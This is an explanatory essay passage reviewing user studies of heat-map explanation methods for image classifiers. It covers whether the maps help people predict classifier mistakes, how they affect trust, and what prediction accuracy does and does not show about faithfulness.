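Heat maps can make people worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), online workers saw photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and tried to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph: one from SmoothGrad, one from Grad-CAM and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of a picture that best preserves the class score. The better controlled of two experiments gave separate groups of workers the same 200 photographs, and accuracy was 63 per cent with maps and 73 per cent without.

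The other four options were random ImageNet labels, so people could often find the answer by choosing the label that best matched the object. The maps may have distracted them from this strategy. With the maps, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points both for errors in which the classifier had confused similar-looking things (from 84 to 66 per cent) and for errors that probably came from its reliance on the background (from 59 to 41 per cent). Because people saw all five maps together, the experiment can't show whether SmoothGrad alone would have lowered accuracy.

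### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

Whether a heat map helps people seems to depend more on the question they have to answer than on the method used to make the map. Müller reviewed 68 user studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), 47 of which compared heat maps with no maps. Of those 47, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 per cent found no effect in at least one, and 30 per cent found harm. Heat maps helped most consistently when people had to discover that a classifier relied on something it shouldn't, such as the snow behind a wolf. They rarely helped people, even medical experts, to classify pictures themselves.

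Showing which parts of an image a classifier uses is enough to reveal that it relies on snow, but not to explain why it confuses two kinds of fox. Suppose the classifier separates the foxes by the shape of their ears. Even a perfectly faithful map would highlight the ears for both, and the reader still wouldn't know which shape the classifier associates with which fox. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked more alike in the two classes. They compared only three tasks, but this explanation fits the fox results well.

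A faithful explanation can also be too complicated to use. Colin and colleagues point out that a full list of a network's weights would be entirely faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. In a less extreme case, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to participants, though they may still have been faithful.

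People can also accept a map as correct because it highlights the object they would have used themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. It is especially likely with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps can show a recognisable animal even when the network has random weights.

### When a map raises trust

The main study by Nguyen and colleagues tested none of the five methods, but it shows how maps can affect how willing people are to believe a classifier. They showed 320 people photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, and others saw one from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

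On ImageNet photographs, two thirds of them mislabelled, people were right 72.4 per cent of the time when they saw only the classifier's confidence, 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 72.1 per cent with the maps that ignored the classifier. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, Extremal Perturbation reduced accuracy from 61.7 to 56.7 per cent. People who saw Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation maps tended to accept the classifier's label more often. This lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong, but would raise it when most are right, even if people were no better at spotting errors.

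Some experiments on text suggest that simply showing people an explanation can raise their trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which a program judged whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words increased people's trust in its verdicts even when the words were chosen at random. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites similar findings for wrong explanations. For images, Müller lists five studies in which heat maps made people agree more with a classifier without making them more accurate. In another study, maps led physicians to diagnose disease in healthy patients' images.

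Heat maps don't always raise trust. Ribeiro and colleagues' students trusted the husky classifier less after seeing that it used the snow. In studies by Adebayo and colleagues, maps made people less willing to recommend a biased dog classifier. Müller adds that the maps made people more willing to recommend a sound one. Kares and colleagues cite a review in which only about half the studies found that explanations increased trust compared with random explanations or none.

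In their own experiment, trust did not differ significantly between Guided Backpropagation, LIME and Grad-CAM. Participants in all three groups rated their satisfaction with the maps at about 3.9 out of 5. After the practice rounds, 96 per cent said they understood how to use the maps, but participants then misjudged more than a third of the photographs. Asking users whether an explanation is satisfying is therefore a poor way to find out whether they learnt anything from it.

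### What good predictions prove

A user study that also tests people without maps can establish that one method's maps help a certain group of people with a certain task, but not which pixels the classifier used. Suppose a program adds a red dot to the corner of the picture whenever the classifier answers "wolf". People who saw the dots would predict every answer correctly and learn nothing about the reasons. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during their tests to prevent this, but an unfaithful map could still help. If a map wrongly highlighted the wolf's paws, a person might notice the snow around them and correctly guess that the classifier was using the snow.

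Poor predictions are just as ambiguous, because the map may be wrong, it may be right but hard to read, or the task may require knowledge that no map of locations contains. To find out which, a developer still needs to edit the pictures or test the map on a network whose behaviour is known.

The evidence from studies with people also varies widely across the five methods. SmoothGrad has the best support, with clear gains over no map in two of Colin and colleagues' three tasks. Alqaraawi and colleagues measured a small gain for LRP with one propagation rule. LIME helped the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study notice the snow, but that study had no control group. Guided Backpropagation was compared only with other maps in these studies, and SHAP was not tested beyond the pilot.
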